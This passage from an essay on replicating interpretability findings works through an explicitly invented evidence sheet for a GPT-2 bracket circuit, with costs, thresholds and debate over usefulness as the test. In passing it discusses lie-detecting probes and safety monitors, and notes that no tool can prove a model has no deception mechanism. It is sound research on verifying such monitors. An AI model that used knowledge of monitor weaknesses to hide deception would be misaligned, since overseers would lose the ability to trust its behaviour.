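
### An evidence sheet for an invented claim

An invented example illustrates what these proposals would require together. A researcher studies one of Stanford's five copies of GPT-2 small and claims that 40 of its 32,491 edges carry the type of an open bracket to the end of the text, so that the model closes "[" with "]" instead of ")". The researcher found the edges with EAP-IG, using 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the bracket. The circuit formed by these edges has a faithfulness of 84% on 200 new prompts. The researcher can also recover the bracket type from layer 7 with a linear probe.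 Before anyone repeats the study, the researcher decides that the circuit counts as found again if 40 edges reach a faithfulness of at least 75%.

The table covers all six ways of repeating the finding, plus a control. Resampling and changes of settings are on separate lines. All the results are made up.

| Repetition | Invented result | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same graphics card and on a different one | Same 40 edges on the first; 39 of them on the second (Jaccard 0.95) | 4,600 |
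| Resample the prompts 100 times | Mean Jaccard 0.74; 31 edges recur in at least 95 circuits and reach 81% faithfulness alone | 20,200 |
| Try eight analysis settings | Jaccard with the original 0.38 to 0.90; faithfulness 78% to 86% | 18,400 |
| Retrain the probe on 20 new samples | 96% to 98% accurate; about 50% with shuffled labels | 10,500 |
| Retrain the network (Stanford's other four copies) | Found in three; 35% faithfulness in the fourth | 9,200 |
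| Reimplement from the description | First attempt shares 22 edges (Jaccard 0.38); corrected version shares 36 (0.82) | 23,000 |
| Try another model (Gemma 2 2B) | Not recovered; best 40 edges reach 22% faithfulness | 46,000 |
| Control: train the probe on 20 random networks | 70% to 83% accurate | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | **151,900** |

A complete repetition of finding and testing a circuit with EAP-IG takes about 2,300 runs, where one run means passing one prompt through GPT-2 small once. Calculating the gradients takes about as much compute as two runs, so each of the five interpolation points takes three. With the clean and corrupted passes, that makes 17 runs per pair of prompts, or 1,700 for 100 pairs. Testing the circuit on 200 new prompts takes three passes each, which adds 600 runs.

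Resampling reuses the saved edge scores and the full model's outputs, so each circuit requires only one pass per test prompt. The reimplementation includes nine trial attempts. Gemma 2 2B is about 20 times as large as GPT-2 small, so each of its runs counts as 20 GPT-2 small runs.

With prompts of 20 tokens, the whole sheet needs about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. A consumer graphics card performing ten trillion operations per second would finish in 75 seconds, and even a very inefficient program should take no more than a few hours. Scoring every edge exactly on the original prompts would take 43 times as many runs as the sheet. The main burden is the time someone must spend writing the second version of the code.

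These results would change the claim. The circuit misses the threshold of 0.8, but 31 of its edges recur almost every time and account for nearly all of its effect, so the researcher should claim those and describe the other nine as uncertain. The first reimplementation failed because the researcher had discarded prompts the model got wrong and left this out of the description. The mechanism appeared in three of four retrained networks, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since three or more successes would occur about 5% of the time even if only a quarter of training runs produced it. The probe scores higher on the trained network than on any of the 20 random networks, but its scores on those are also well above chance, so much of its accuracy does not depend on training.

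The Gemma result is the hardest to interpret. Gemma may use a different mechanism, or it may need more than 40 edges because it has more components. It is therefore accurate to report the result as "not recovered with 40 edges", but "does not generalise" would overstate it.

### When retraining is impossible

The retraining check on the evidence sheet takes little compute only because Stanford had already trained the other copies. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 300 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 400,000 times the compute for the whole evidence sheet. Nobody will retrain a frontier model to check a circuit, and Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing becomes prohibitive at that scale.

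Anyone with access to the model can still complete the other lines. The researcher can leave the retraining line blank and limit the claim to one network. This is enough for a monitor that a company will use only on that network, though the company should repeat the test after any further training. Evidence for claims about language models in general has to come from small models for now.

### Numbers instead of verdicts

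A score such as "replicated in five of six tests" should not replace the sheet. Buzbas and Devezer argue that, under realistic differences between experiments, a long series of yes/no verdicts cannot reliably distinguish a finding that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time. A yes/no verdict also discards most of what the researchers measured. In the invented example, the first reimplementation would count as a failure, although readers can tell from the numbers and the cause together that the circuit was fine and the description was incomplete.

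Someone eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company should rely on a monitor. They can choose a threshold that suits the consequences of being wrong, but only if the sheet includes the underlying numbers.

### Is usefulness the better test?

Neel Nanda and other researchers take the more pragmatic view that the best test of an interpretability finding is whether it helps with a real task. If a probe catches lies that other methods miss, it may matter little whether its direction is unique or would reappear with another seed. This approach avoids arguments over which circuit is correct and directs effort towards results people can use. It also has an advantage over the reporting rules above, because a finding can satisfy all of them and still be useless.

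*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim but argues that tests of usefulness also need controls and error bars. Without them, a researcher cannot tell whether a method is better than a simple alternative or only did well by chance. Lan and colleagues add that someone has to define what it means for a method to work. The lie detectors that favored obedient wrong answers, for example, looked useful until researchers ran a test that separated honesty from obedience.

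How much of the evidence sheet a finding needs depends on its intended use. A lie detector for one model mainly needs tests on new kinds of lies, a strong baseline and a check after each model update, while the overlap between circuits hardly matters. But some claims cannot be tested directly by any practical task. For example, building a useful tool cannot prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because the tool may work on every case tried so far and still miss an important one that nobody has tried.
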